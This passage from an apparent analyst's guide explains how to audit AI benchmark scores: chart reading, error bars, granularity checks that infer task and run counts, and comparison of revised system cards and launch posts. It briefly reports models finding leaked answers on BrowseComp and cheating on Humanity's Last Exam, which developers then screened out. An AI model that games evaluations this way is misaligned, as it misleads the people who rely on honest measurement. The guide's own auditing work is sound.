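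Similar curves can also come from different experiments. For its multi-agent tests on ProgramBench, Anthropic graded the unfinished work at intervals during each run. Each point on the curve shows what the average score would have been if every task had stopped at that number of tokens. A model that knew about the limit in advance might have worked differently and scored higher. For Chartography, a test of reading professional charts, Anthropic instead ran the model five times at each effort level.

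The horizontal axis also needs a definition. In the multi-agent tests, Anthropic counts the tokens used by all agents together and calculates cost assuming that the system always reuses stored input when it can. Its latency figures combine measured tool time with processing time estimated from token counts, so they are not clock times. A competitor's measured bills and waiting times would not be comparable with these figures.

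### Error bars

The same error bar can have several meanings. Suppose a score is the average of five runs and its error bar extends 2 points in each direction. The standard error of the average is 0.9 points if the bar shows the standard deviation of the runs, 1.0 if it shows a 95% confidence interval, and 2.0 if it shows the standard error itself.

It also matters whether the error bar reflects variation between tasks or only between runs. Anthropic specifies variation across tasks for its multi-agent ProgramBench curves, but labels the Chartography bars only "95% CI". For Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, it reports a score of 23.58% with "± 0.48, n=5" but doesn't define the ±.

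A rough calculation narrows down the possibilities. With 1,235 tasks and five independent runs, a standard error that accounted for the choice of tasks would be at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2358 \times 0.7642}{1235 \times 5}} \approx 0.0054$$

or 0.54 points. The published 0.48 is smaller, so it probably describes only the variation between runs.

Symmetric error bars can also provide a second measurement of the score, because the midpoint between their two ends should match the top of the bar or the center of the marker.

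### How accurate the readings are

The table below converts some published error rates into percentage points for a score of 70%. The studies used different charts and measures, so the comparison is rough.

| Method | Reported accuracy | Equivalent on a score of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Vector coordinates (Sun and Xiao) | Median error about 0.09% | 0.06 points |
| AI agent with tools (Zhang and colleagues) | Median error 0.39%, counting only answers within 5% | 0.27 points |
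| People using WebPlotDigitizer (Zhang and colleagues) | 89% of readings confirmed within 2% | 1.4 points |
| AI model looking at an unlabeled chart (He and colleagues) | Average error 7.2–7.4% | About 5 points |

The figure for people comes from the checks done for the PlotGround benchmark. Reviewers measured 1,205 values and flagged 131 that differed from the reference answer by more than 2% or that they couldn't read reliably. Some of those reference answers were wrong, which makes the reviewers look less accurate than they were. But the benchmark favored large, uncrowded marks that are easy to measure.

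AI models have quickly improved at reading values off charts. In *Chat BCG* (2024), GPT-4o and Gemini Flash were off by more than 50% on average when they read unlabeled charts. In *PlotChain* (Ravishankara, 2026), the best of four models got about 80% of values within tolerances meant to reflect human precision. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 newer models, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, was within 5% of the true value on 87.5% of questions and within 2% on 73.8%. At that rate, it would misread a score of 70% by more than 1.4 points about a quarter of the time.

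Models tend to report the nearest labeled tick instead of the value between ticks. When Zhang and colleagues showed the 16 models a bar with a value of 4.99 on an axis labeled up to 4, eight answered exactly 4. This mistake is especially hard to notice on a benchmark chart because the result would look like an ordinary round score.

Models do much better when they can measure the image instead of just looking at it. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored 29.6% on Chartography without tools and 83.0% when it could crop the image and run code. Gemini 4 Argon (71.6%) and GPT-6 Astra (71%) led Surge AI's Chartography leaderboard in November 2026. The agent that Zhang and colleagues tested got 90.0% of its answers within 5%, usually by enlarging the chart and measuring pixel positions in code.

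Taking the median of repeated readings improves accuracy somewhat. In *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026) ran a small chart-reading model 20 times on each of 1,000 charts, and its output varied on 99.4% of them. Taking the median raised accuracy for all five models they tried. The largest gain was from 35.1 to 43.2 out of 100, and the smallest was less than one point. A median can't correct an error that most of the readings share, such as the bias toward a labeled tick.

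A person can catch such errors by plotting the model's values back onto the chart. In a study by He and colleagues, 12 people did this and dragged any misplaced marker to the right position. They took about half a minute per chart, whether it had six values or 15, and an experimenter confirmed that each result was accurate to the pixel.

### From a rough reading to an exact score

If the analyst knows the number of tasks, even a rough reading can give an exact score. With 41 tasks, each run once and graded pass or fail, the possible scores are 2.4 points apart. The bar above was measured at 70.75%, with an error of up to 0.5 points, so the true score must be between 70.25% and 71.25%. The only possible score in that range is 29 out of 41, or 70.73%.

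With 500 tasks, the possible scores are only 0.2 points apart, and five of them fit the reading, from 352 solved tasks (70.4%) to 356 (71.2%). A reading always identifies a single score if its error is less than half the spacing, which is $50/N$ points for $N$ tasks. That is 1.2 points for 41 tasks and 0.1 points for 500. Vector coordinates are usually precise enough to meet the 0.1-point limit, but pixel measurements on this chart are not.

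Averaging over several runs brings the possible scores closer together. Five runs of 41 tasks produce 205 grades, so the spacing falls to about 0.5 points and two possible scores fit the same chart reading. Partial credit can remove the fixed spacing.

Sometimes no possible score fits the reading. A reading of 72.0% with the same error can't come from one run of 41 tasks, because the nearest possible scores are 70.7% and 73.2%. Either the calibration is wrong or the developer used a different number of tasks or runs. The analyst can investigate which if the document also prints exact percentages.

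## Inferring task and run counts from percentages

An analyst can often infer a missing task count from the gaps between possible percentage scores, and can test a stated count the same way. This method is called a granularity check. Knowing the gaps can also let the analyst turn a rough chart reading into an exact score.

### The GRIM test in psychology

*The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) introduced the idea in psychology. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". In many psychology studies, people answer on a scale of whole numbers, such as 1 to 7. Their answers add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a whole number divided by the number of people. For example, a mean of 5.27 from 43 people is impossible, because a total of 226 gives 5.26 and a total of 227 gives 5.28.

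Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent articles in leading journals and found 71 they could test. Of those, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several. These figures show how common reporting errors are, but not what caused them.

Such tests are becoming routine in medicine. *An overview of tools for detecting irregularities in reported summary statistics* mentions that all systematic health reviews by Cochrane, a research network, will have to include a set of forensic checks.

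*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) describes how machine learning researchers used a related method to analyze more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in retinal images. Most of the papers ranked algorithms using scores that weren't directly comparable, even though they all used the same test images.

### The check for benchmarks

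In a pass-or-fail benchmark, the grades add up to the number of successful attempts. With $N$ tasks and $r$ runs of each, a published percentage $x$ is possible only if some whole number $c$, from 0 to $Nr$, makes $100c/(Nr)$ round to $x$. If $x$ has $D$ decimal places, the condition is

$$x - \frac{1}{2}\cdot 10^{-D} \;\le\; \frac{100\,c}{Nr} \;<\; x + \frac{1}{2}\cdot 10^{-D}$$

It's enough to try the whole number nearest to $xNr/100$. If that one fails, all the others do too.

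The possible scores are $100/(Nr)$ points apart. Once that spacing is no larger than one unit in the last printed digit, every rounded value is possible and the check has no power. This happens when

$$Nr \ge 10^{D+2}$$

The limit is therefore 100 grades for whole percentages, 1,000 for one decimal place and 10,000 for two. Below the limit, the share of impossible values is about $1 - Nr/10^{D+2}$. This formula is adapted from *GRIM*, a guide to the scrutiny software package, which runs the test. With 41 tasks, one run and one decimal place, about 96% of values are impossible, so an incorrect score would rarely pass the test. With the 990 grades behind Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores, only 1% of values are impossible.

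The check must use the number of decimal places printed on the page. If a spreadsheet turns 83.0 into 83, the check becomes ten times less strict.

### Searching for an unknown number of tasks

If the number of tasks is missing, the analyst can try every total in turn:

1. Collect several scores on the same version of the benchmark, printed to the same precision. Leave out 0% and 100%, which fit any total.
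2. Starting from 1, test each total against every score.
3. Keep the totals that fit all of them. The smallest is the leading candidate, and its multiples will fit as well.
4. Stop well before the limit, because large totals begin to fit by coincidence.
5. Compare the result with the benchmark's documentation.

One score is rarely enough to infer the total. A random one-decimal score fits a total of $N$ with a probability of about $N/1000$, and $k$ unrelated scores all fit it with a probability of about $(N/1000)^k$. Adding these probabilities over totals from 1 to 41 gives an expected 0.86 coincidental fits for one score, 0.02 for two and 0.0007 for three.

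The last step matters because a search can return several answers. The scrutiny guide describes a study that reported means of 5.3 and 4.71 for two groups totaling 40 people, without giving the size of either group. Two groups of 20 don't fit those means. Researchers who investigated the study proposed groups of 17 and 23, but the software also returned 19 and 21, and 16 and 24.

### The number of problems in FrontierMath Tier 4

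FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra lists scores on version 2 of Tier 4 but doesn't give the number of problems. The scores are 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for both Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5.

No total up to 250 fits all of these. Without Sol's 83.0%, the search gives a clear answer:

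| Score | Totals below 100 that fit | Problems solved out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | 41, 42, 82, 83, 84, 85 | 40 |
| 87.8% | 41, 49, 74, 82, 90, 98 | 36 |
| 73.2% | 41, 56, 71, 82, 97 | 30 |

Only 41 and 82 appear in every row, so 41 is the smallest total that fits all three scores. Only multiples of 41 fit until 254, which fits by coincidence.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* confirms the answer. The set has 43 problems, two of which are public, and scores cover only the 41 private ones unless stated otherwise. Each answer earns either 1 point or 0, as the check requires.

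The same arithmetic rules out a test set of all 43 problems, or of the 48 private problems that Tier 4 had before Epoch AI corrected it. It also rules out a set of 28 problems, even if the three scores are averages over as many as nine runs. This matters because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had exclusive access to 28 of those 48 problems.

The remaining score, Sol's 83.0%, doesn't match a single run of the 41 problems, since solving 34 gives 82.9% and solving 35 gives 85.4%. Averaging over multiple runs doesn't easily explain it either, because it would take at least 20 runs for any total of solved problems to round to 83.0%.

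The most likely explanation is that someone added a decimal place to a whole number. In its July launch post for GPT-5.6, OpenAI listed Sol at "83%" in a row where most other scores have a decimal. The only count out of 41 that rounds to 83% is 34. Assuming one run, Sol therefore solved 34 problems, and its score to one decimal place should be 82.9%.

Sol's score on the easier problems, Tiers 1–3, supports this explanation. The July post lists it as "89%", and a later copy of the Astra post has 89.0%. The private set has 285 problems, and no number of solved problems gives 89.0%, since 253 would be 88.8% and 254 would be 89.1%. The other six scores in the July row all fit 285 problems. Two of them are also printed as whole numbers, 87% and 80%, but these fit as 87.0% and 80.0%. The table therefore probably dropped only a final zero from each, and Sol's score seems to be the only one that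 lost a nonzero decimal.

The Astra post gives Astra's Tier 4 score as 98% in its introduction and 97.6% in its table. Copying the first figure into a table as 98.0% would create another impossible score.

Converting percentages to counts also makes the gaps easier to interpret. Fable 5.1's 4.8-point lead over Sol amounts to two problems, which is small even before accounting for sampling noise.

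### Detecting averages over several runs

A total of 82 could mean 41 problems run twice, so the search alone doesn't rule out averaging. But if developers had averaged two runs, about half of the scores would correspond to an odd number of successes out of 82 and wouldn't fit 41. Across the two OpenAI posts, seven models have one-decimal Tier 4 scores that fit 41. If all seven scores were averages of two runs, the chance that they would all fit 41 would be about 1 in 128, so single runs are much more likely.

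Inferring run counts from percentages doesn't show how many runs a developer made before choosing one to publish. OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort level, and the best of several single runs has the same spacing between possible scores as any other single run.

When the number of tasks is known, a score that doesn't fit it can reveal averaging. OpenAI's set of 20 recent browser flaws is a good example. One run of 20 tasks can only produce multiples of 5%, but OpenAI reports 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol, along with 11.5% for Sol when it hit fewer limits. Testing these scores against different numbers of runs gives:

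| Runs per task | Total grades | 39.0% | 5.5% | 11.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | No | No | No |
| 5 | 100 | 39 | No | No |
| 10 | 200 | 78 | 11 | 23 |

Ten is the smallest number of runs that fits all three scores, and the next is 20. This assumes OpenAI graded each attempt only by whether it achieved arbitrary code execution, meaning the attacker could run any program on the target. OpenAI describes the test that way, but the original ExploitBench also gives credit for intermediate steps. If the new version does too, the calculation doesn't apply.

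A pass@k score can help separate the number of tasks from the number of runs. If a developer makes exactly $k$ attempts at each task, pass@k is a whole number of tasks divided by $N$, while pass@1 is a whole number of attempts divided by $Nk$. On SRE-Bench, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 99.2% of tasks within four attempts and Sol solved 68.7%. These scores fit 260 and 180 tasks out of 262, the total that Vals AI used in its own evaluation. The smallest total that fits both scores is 131, so the search would have given the wrong answer without the count from Vals AI.

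The single-attempt scores on SRE-Bench, 88.0% for Astra and 55.9% for Sol, don't match any whole number of passes in one run of 262 tasks. If the task count is right, they must be averages over several runs, and OpenAI probably averaged the same four attempts. We can't confirm the number four from the percentages, because two runs would also fit, and four runs produce 1,048 grades, which is enough to fit any percentage rounded to one decimal place.

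### Scores the check can't test

Many repeated runs can make the check useless even on a small benchmark. Cybench has 40 hacking-contest challenges, of which Anthropic ran 35. A digest of Anthropic's results, *Cybench*, lists pass@1 scores of 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, each from 30 trials per challenge. That makes 1,050 grades per model, more than ten times the limit for a fraction with two decimal places. Any count of successes from 930 to 939 would round to 0.89, and the scores would also be consistent with running all 40 challenges. The 1.00 listed for Claude Opus 4.6 could include up to five failures.

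Partial credit creates many more possible scores. If each of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks could earn credit in tenths, a single run's score could rise in 1,080 equal steps, enough to produce every one-decimal percentage. The real checkpoints have varying weights, which can make the spacing finer still. The share of tasks completed in full still comes from a simple count, so the analyst should test that figure instead if the developer publishes it.

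Rubric grades, which award points for meeting written criteria, have the same problem. HealthBench Professional also adjusts its scores for answer length, so the final number need not match a count of anything. FrontierCode's scores and BenchCAD's measurements of overlapping shapes are also unsuitable for inferring counts.

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend partly on how a model's number of actions compares with a human baseline, so Astra's 99.9% doesn't mean that it solved 999 of every 1,000 levels. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. That percentage is a share of levels, so the check could be applied to it.

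Averages of category scores need a different calculation. On the benchmark's own leaderboard, Cybench works out the percentage of subtasks solved within each task and then averages those percentages across tasks. If there are $J$ groups with sizes $n_1,\ldots,n_J$, the published score is possible only if whole numbers $c_1,\ldots,c_J$, each no larger than its group, make

$$\frac{100}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{c_j}{n_j}$$

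round to $x$. The software package *mlscorecheck* (2023) tests averages of this kind with integer linear programming, a method for finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of constraints. It needs the group sizes, which launch posts seldom give. It also has less power than the ordinary check. Two groups of 28 and 20 tasks can produce 257 different averages, compared with 49 possible scores for the same 48 tasks counted together.

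If a document gives both the group scores and the overall score, the analyst can tell whether the overall score weights problems or groups equally. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the original Tier 4. It solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held out. Those percentages correspond to 7 and 11 problems, for a total of 18 out of 48, or 37.5%, which rounds to 38%. Averaging the two group scores would have given 40%, so Epoch AI weighted all the problems equally.

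Scores on groups of problems can narrow down a count that the overall score leaves open. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, which could mean it solved 144, 145 or 146. It scored 52% on 237 of them, which means it solved 123 or 124, and 42% on the other 53, which means it solved 22, so the total must be 145 or 146. Readers don't have to infer counts that are published with the percentages. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, for example, gives GPT-5.2 Pro's score as "15/48 (31%)".

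### When a score fails

A failed check means the score, the assumed number of grades or the assumed scoring rule is wrong. Many innocent explanations are possible, and the analyst should work through them before considering suspicious ones.

Rounding is the easiest to check. A developer may have added a false decimal or cut off the extra digits instead of rounding them. Cutting them off would turn 40 of 41 into 97.5% instead of 97.6%. Software also differs on exact halves. One success in 16 is 6.25%, which becomes 6.3% under the usual rule but 6.2% in programs that round halves to the nearest even digit. The scrutiny package accepts either result by default.

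The number of graded tasks may also differ from the size of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that one of the 290 problems in Grok 4's run on Tiers 1–3 went unscored because the server sent no response. For DeepSeek-V3.2, Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 problems after repeated connection errors. Three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 Tier 4 attempts also kept failing for technical reasons, but Epoch AI marked them as incorrect, so the total stayed at 48. The score passes the check, though it may understate the model's ability.

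The analyst may also have misunderstood how the score was built. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over a study of whether men respond to the scent of women's sexual arousal. A critic assumed that each participant had given one rating and found several means that appeared impossible. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, so the correct denominator was two or three times as large. With that denominator, some of the means were possible. An analyst who overlooks repeated runs of a benchmark would likewise use too small a denominator.

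System cards sometimes contain simple errors too. Four days after its first corrections to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic changed the model's score on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions with images, from 70.7% to 70.6%. A score may also come from an older version of the benchmark or from another tester's run.

The analyst should rule these out before considering whether a developer dropped tasks to improve a score or made up a number. The check can't prove either, and it can miss both. A developer who removed nine hard tasks from a set of 50 would publish scores that fit a count of 41 tasks exactly.

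The analyst should state the assumptions along with the result. For example, "83.0% is impossible for one run of 41 pass-or-fail problems, rounded to one decimal place" is accurate, while "OpenAI's score is wrong" leaves out the conditions and suggests an error larger than 0.1 points.

Some percentages still can't be matched to a single task and run count. The July post lists GPT-5.5 at 72.5% on Tier 4, but 29 of 41 is 70.7% and 30 of 41 is 73.2%. The score fits 29 of 40, so one problem may have gone unscored. If so, the run didn't follow Epoch AI's default limit of 2% failed attempts, adopted in November 2025, because one problem in 41 is 2.4%. An average of seven runs would also fit, at 208 successes out of 287. The recording sheet should list both possibilities for this score and leave its task and run counts unresolved.

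## Comparing versions of the same document

When a score doesn't fit any task count, or two documents report it differently, another version of the same document can sometimes show the missing setting. Developers correct their system cards and launch posts after publishing them, which gives the analyst two scores for one test. The difference between them is often easier to interpret than either score alone, because most of the setup stayed the same.

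### Finding and converting the changes

1. Collect every version. Besides archived copies of web pages and earlier PDFs, look for drafts that journalists received under embargo (a promise not to publish before a set time), translations, and later system cards that restate the scores of older models.
2. Put the versions in order. A change happened between the last copy with the old score and the first with the new one. The wording can help to order undated copies. In an early copy of the GPT-6 Astra post, OpenAI offers the model through its own API and AWS, and later copies add Microsoft Azure.
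3. List every number that differs, including numbers in charts. Read the changelog, but compare the documents too, because a changelog contains only what the developer chose to record.
4. Convert each difference into a number of tasks.
5. Look for a setting that explains the difference. If you can't find one, record both scores and leave the setting as "not stated".

For the fourth step, suppose both versions use the same $N$ tasks and $r$ runs and print $D$ decimal places. If the score falls from $x_1$ to $x_2$, the number of successes lost is

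$$k = \frac{Nr\,(x_1-x_2)}{100}$$

Rounding can put this estimate off by up to $Nr/10^{D+2}$. If that error is less than one half, only one whole number fits.

The formula doesn't apply if the developer changed the tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic replaced a chart in the Claude Opus 4.5 card. The original chart showed scores on the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, an older reasoning benchmark, and the new one showed scores on an unpublished set. Anthropic also corrected a statement about training. The model had trained on a reshuffled mix of the public training and test tasks, so the original chart could have included scores on tasks the model had already seen.

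Restated scores can also change without anyone correcting an error. In the Claude Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic gives older models' rates of harmless responses and warns that they differ from those in earlier cards because it had since added prompts and another language, Hindi.

A changelog entry can be ambiguous about which model's score changed. The entry for MMMU-Pro in the Opus 4.6 card lists only a change from 70.7% to 70.6%. In the section it refers to, 70.6% is the score for Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.6 scored 73.9% under the same conditions.

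### Three solutions on BrowseComp

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that a model answers by searching the web. A model can sometimes find a leaked answer instead of working it out, so Anthropic screens the records of its runs for such cases. On March 6, 2026, Anthropic changed two Opus 4.6 scores after improving the screening. The single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%, and the multi-agent score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

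Both scores fell by 0.24 points. For one run of 1,266 questions, the formula gives a loss of 3.04 correct answers, with an error of at most 0.13, so each score lost exactly three. The single agent went from 1,063 correct answers to 1,060, and the team from 1,099 to 1,096. This agrees with the changelog, where Anthropic reports marking three of the single agent's solutions as incorrect.

If the card had not given the number of questions, an analyst could have inferred it from the three lost solutions and the scores. Three solutions account for a drop of 0.24 points, so the total must be between 1,200 and 1,304, allowing for rounding. Seven totals in that range fit both single-agent scores, but only 1,266 also fits both team scores.

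Anthropic averaged most of the card's scores over five trials, but five runs of BrowseComp would have produced 6,330 grades, and changing three of them would have moved the score by only 0.05 points. The BrowseComp scores therefore came from single runs, which the BrowseComp section doesn't state.

Rounding makes a similar change less informative. On February 17, Anthropic lowered the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, from 53.1% to 53.0% after finding three more cases of cheating. Because the scores are rounded to one decimal place, the model could have lost between one and four correct answers, so the drop is consistent with three but doesn't confirm that number.

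An automated comparison of the two PDFs' text could easily miss the change to the single-agent score, because outside the changelog that score appears only in two charts. The team score appears in the text, as 86.8% in the February version and 86.6% in the March version.

### Different remedies for the same problem

The team of agents and the single agent each lost three answers, but for different reasons. The new screening flagged 11 of the team's solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 questions, and the team got eight right again. Anthropic did not rerun the single agent's three questions.

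| | First score | Solutions flagged | Remedy | Revised score | Score with all flagged solutions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1,063 (83.97%) | 3 | Marked wrong | 1,060 (83.73%) | 1,060 (83.73%) |
| Team of agents | 1,099 (86.81%) | 11 | Reran the questions | 1,096 (86.57%) | 1,088 (85.94%) |

Marking a solution wrong assumes the model would have failed without the leak, so it gives the lowest possible corrected score. A rerun gives the model a fair attempt at the question. The team's published lead over the single agent is 36 questions, or 2.8 points. If Anthropic had marked all the flagged solutions wrong, the lead would be 28 questions, or 2.2 points. If it had rerun all of them, the single agent could have recovered up to three answers, leaving a lead of 2.6 to 2.8 points.

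Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration. On a chart of accuracy against token limit, the highest point on the Opus 4.6 curve has therefore had stricter screening than the others. Comparisons along the curve should use the old 83.97%, which had the same screening as the other points, but the new 83.73% is the better estimate of what the model can do.

In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults affecting two problems in the original FrontierMath Tier 4. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI could regrade the answers it already had. The other was in the problem statement, which made the old answers useless, so Epoch AI reran that problem for every model that had scored over 10%. Models at or below 10% kept their old results, and each could be missing credit for one problem in 48, or 2.1 percentage points. Epoch AI numbered the corrected benchmark 1.1.4, so analysts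 can tell which scores predate the correction.

### The revisions to the Astra post

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra changed more often than Anthropic's card, and the changes are harder to explain. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post for Fortune. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, withdrew it, and put it back up later that afternoon. Scores on five benchmarks changed between the copy archived at 3:11 p.m. and the one archived at about 5:20 p.m.

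The table below adds the scores from a later copy of the post. The numbers in parentheses show how many of the 41 private problems in the current version of Tier 4 were solved.

| Score | September 3, 2:23 p.m. | September 3, about 5:20 p.m. | September 4 | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
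| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% (36) | 78% (32) | 83% (34) | 87.8% (36) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% (34) | 80.5% (33) | 83% (34) | 83.0% (34) |
| Exploits for recent browser flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

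The FrontierMath changes are the largest. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems, while its lead over Fable 5.1 went from four problems to eight, then six, then back to four. Forlini gives no specific reason for these changes. Sol's temporary score of 80.5% is probably a real result from another run or setting, because a mistyped score with one decimal place would match a whole number of problems out of 41 only about 4% of the time. Forlini reports Fable 5.1's temporary scores as whole percentages, so a match there is much weaker evidence that they are real.

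### Matching the changes to settings

The clearest match is Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, which rose from 98.6% in the draft OpenAI sent to journalists to 99.9% in the published post. ARC Prize tested Astra at six effort levels in a harness that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. Astra scored 98.6% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort, two levels lower.

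The draft therefore seems to have used the result from the top effort level, and the final post seems to have used the best result from any level, which is the rule OpenAI states under its tables. The match isn't conclusive, because the six results all lie between 96.7% and 99.9%, and a score picked at random from that range would match one of them about 15% of the time. But the effort levels explain both scores, and OpenAI didn't need to rerun anything to change the score.

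OpenAI has given two explanations for the change in Sol's score on recent browser flaws, probably from 11 successful attempts out of 200 (5.5%) to 23. It told Forlini that it was considering a return to 5.5% because the higher score reflected a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. In the footnote to the later copy, it instead attributes the low score to the 300-turn limit.

Both explanations could be true if the second run used a different effort level as well as fewer limits. The recording sheet should list both explanations, because someone who read only the footnote would think that only the limits mattered. OpenAI's first explanation also suggests that its "maximum at any effort" rule covers only the effort levels customers can buy.

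Astra's gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is 0.2 points, but solving one more of the benchmark's 66 tasks in a single run would add 1.5 points. If OpenAI used all 66 tasks and the same number of runs for both scores, it must have averaged at least nine runs, because fewer runs could not produce both 57.7% and 57.9%. With nine runs, the gain is one more successful attempt out of 594. OpenAI could have regraded a single attempt, although a new set of runs could also have produced such a close score by chance.

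Counting doesn't work for HealthBench Professional, where Fable 5.1's score rose by 1.5 points between versions and Opus 5's rose by 1.9. If OpenAI introduced the Opus 5 fallback for refused questions between versions, that could explain Fable 5.1's increase, but it can't explain Opus 5's. Something that affected both models, such as the grading, probably changed.

The hallucination benchmark is internal, and its size is unknown. The smallest number of test items that fits all the published rates is 213, but a total that small would fit by coincidence about 40% of the time, and many larger totals fit too. The change also looks different in relative and absolute terms. The ratio of Sol's rate to Astra's rose from 2.9 to 4.7, while the gap between them shrank from 8.0 percentage points to 7.4.

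### Translations and news reports as extra versions

OpenAI also published the post in other languages, and the translations don't always match the English version. The later English copy lists Claude Fable 5 at 87.8% (36 problems) on FrontierMath Tier 4, while the Japanese, Spanish and Croatian copies list it at 90.2% (37 problems).

An outside result supports the English figure. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Epoch AI measured 88% for Fable 5 on the same version of Tier 4. That score corresponds to 36 solved problems, since 37 would round to 90%.

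The Dutch copy contains a possible source for the 90.2%. Its table of academic benchmarks seems to belong to a different draft, since it has a column for Gemini 3.7 Flash instead of Gemini 3.8 Flash and an extra row for FrontierMath Tiers 1–3. In that row, 90.2% appears to be the score for Fable 5.1, and someone may have copied it into the wrong row and column of another draft. But Fable 5 would also have scored 90.2% if it had solved 37 problems in a separate run.

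Sol's 83.0% doesn't match any number of solved problems out of 41. In the Dutch table, it has a decimal point, while the other scores in its row have decimal commas, as is normal in Dutch. Someone probably entered or edited that cell separately, which is consistent with the theory that OpenAI added a decimal place to a rounded 83%.

News reports can preserve scores that have since disappeared from a page, but they can also introduce errors. Forlini gives the live score on ARC-AGI-3 as 99.99%, and *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, repeats that figure. ARC Prize's results and both the early and later English copies of the post have 99.9%, so the extra digit is probably a reporting error rather than another revision.

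### The dispute over motive

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model checkpoint, harness and run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance". It also said adjustments between a draft and the final version were normal.

This explanation fits the return to 5.5% for Sol, since the higher score came from a setting that customers couldn't use. It is less convincing for the hallucination rates. OpenAI changed Astra's rate from 4.2% to 2% and had changed it back by the next day. If 4.2% is the best estimate, the first edit made the post less accurate.

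Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious. They told Forlini that a company can rerun tests under different conditions very quickly and that doing so is "better for their marketing". They also criticized the Astra system card for giving almost no details on the hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. The second criticism is easier to support, because without that number an outsider can't tell how many answers changed or whether the change is larger than chance alone would explain.

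Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, found the revisions unsurprising. He said the model checkpoint, configuration, harness and grading are usually still changing in the last days before launch. He would like companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

Of the eight scores that had changed by 5:20 p.m., four changed in Astra's favor: its own hallucination and Terminal-Bench scores improved, and the FrontierMath scores for Fable 5.1 and Sol fell. The other four changes improved competing models' results. This even split doesn't support TNW's conclusion that the pattern "runs mostly one way". If OpenAI had been adjusting the post to flatter Astra, most of the changes should have helped it.

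Only three of the eight changes remain in the later copy. Astra is 0.2 points higher on Terminal-Bench, while Fable 5.1 is 1.5 points higher and Opus 5 is 1.9 points higher on HealthBench Professional. These changes therefore slightly favor Anthropic.

The temporary changes still mattered because they were on the page when most readers first saw it. The largest change lowered the score of Fable 5.1, OpenAI's closest competitor on that benchmark, by almost ten points, which doubled Astra's lead. OpenAI first told Forlini that it had withdrawn the post because of a software bug, then blamed an internet outage, and finally cited a reason that it couldn't disclose but said was unrelated to the scores. These changing explanations make OpenAI's account less reliable, but they aren't evidence that anyone manipulated a score.

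The archived copies show that OpenAI published different scores for the same models within a few hours, but not that it reran any test in that time. It could have chosen between results it already had, as it seems to have done for ARC-AGI-3. To prove that OpenAI kept rerunning tests until the numbers improved, an analyst would need dated records of every run, including unpublished ones, or testimony from someone involved. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had inflated the scores of its Llama 4 model by testing an internal version. According to Forlini, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

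## Restoring tasks that were left out

Once the analyst knows how many tasks a developer ran, they can calculate the lowest and highest possible scores on the full benchmark. Evidence about the missing tasks can then narrow that range.

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose a model scores $s$ on $m$ of a benchmark's $N$ tasks, which means it earned $ms$ points in total. Its score on the full set, $F$, is lowest if it would have failed every missing task and highest if it would have solved them all:

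$$\frac{ms}{N} \;\le\; F \;\le\; \frac{ms+N-m}{N}$$

The width of this interval is $(N-m)/N$, the share of tasks that are missing. The bounds also hold for partial credit and for averages over several runs, because each task still contributes between 0 and 1 point.

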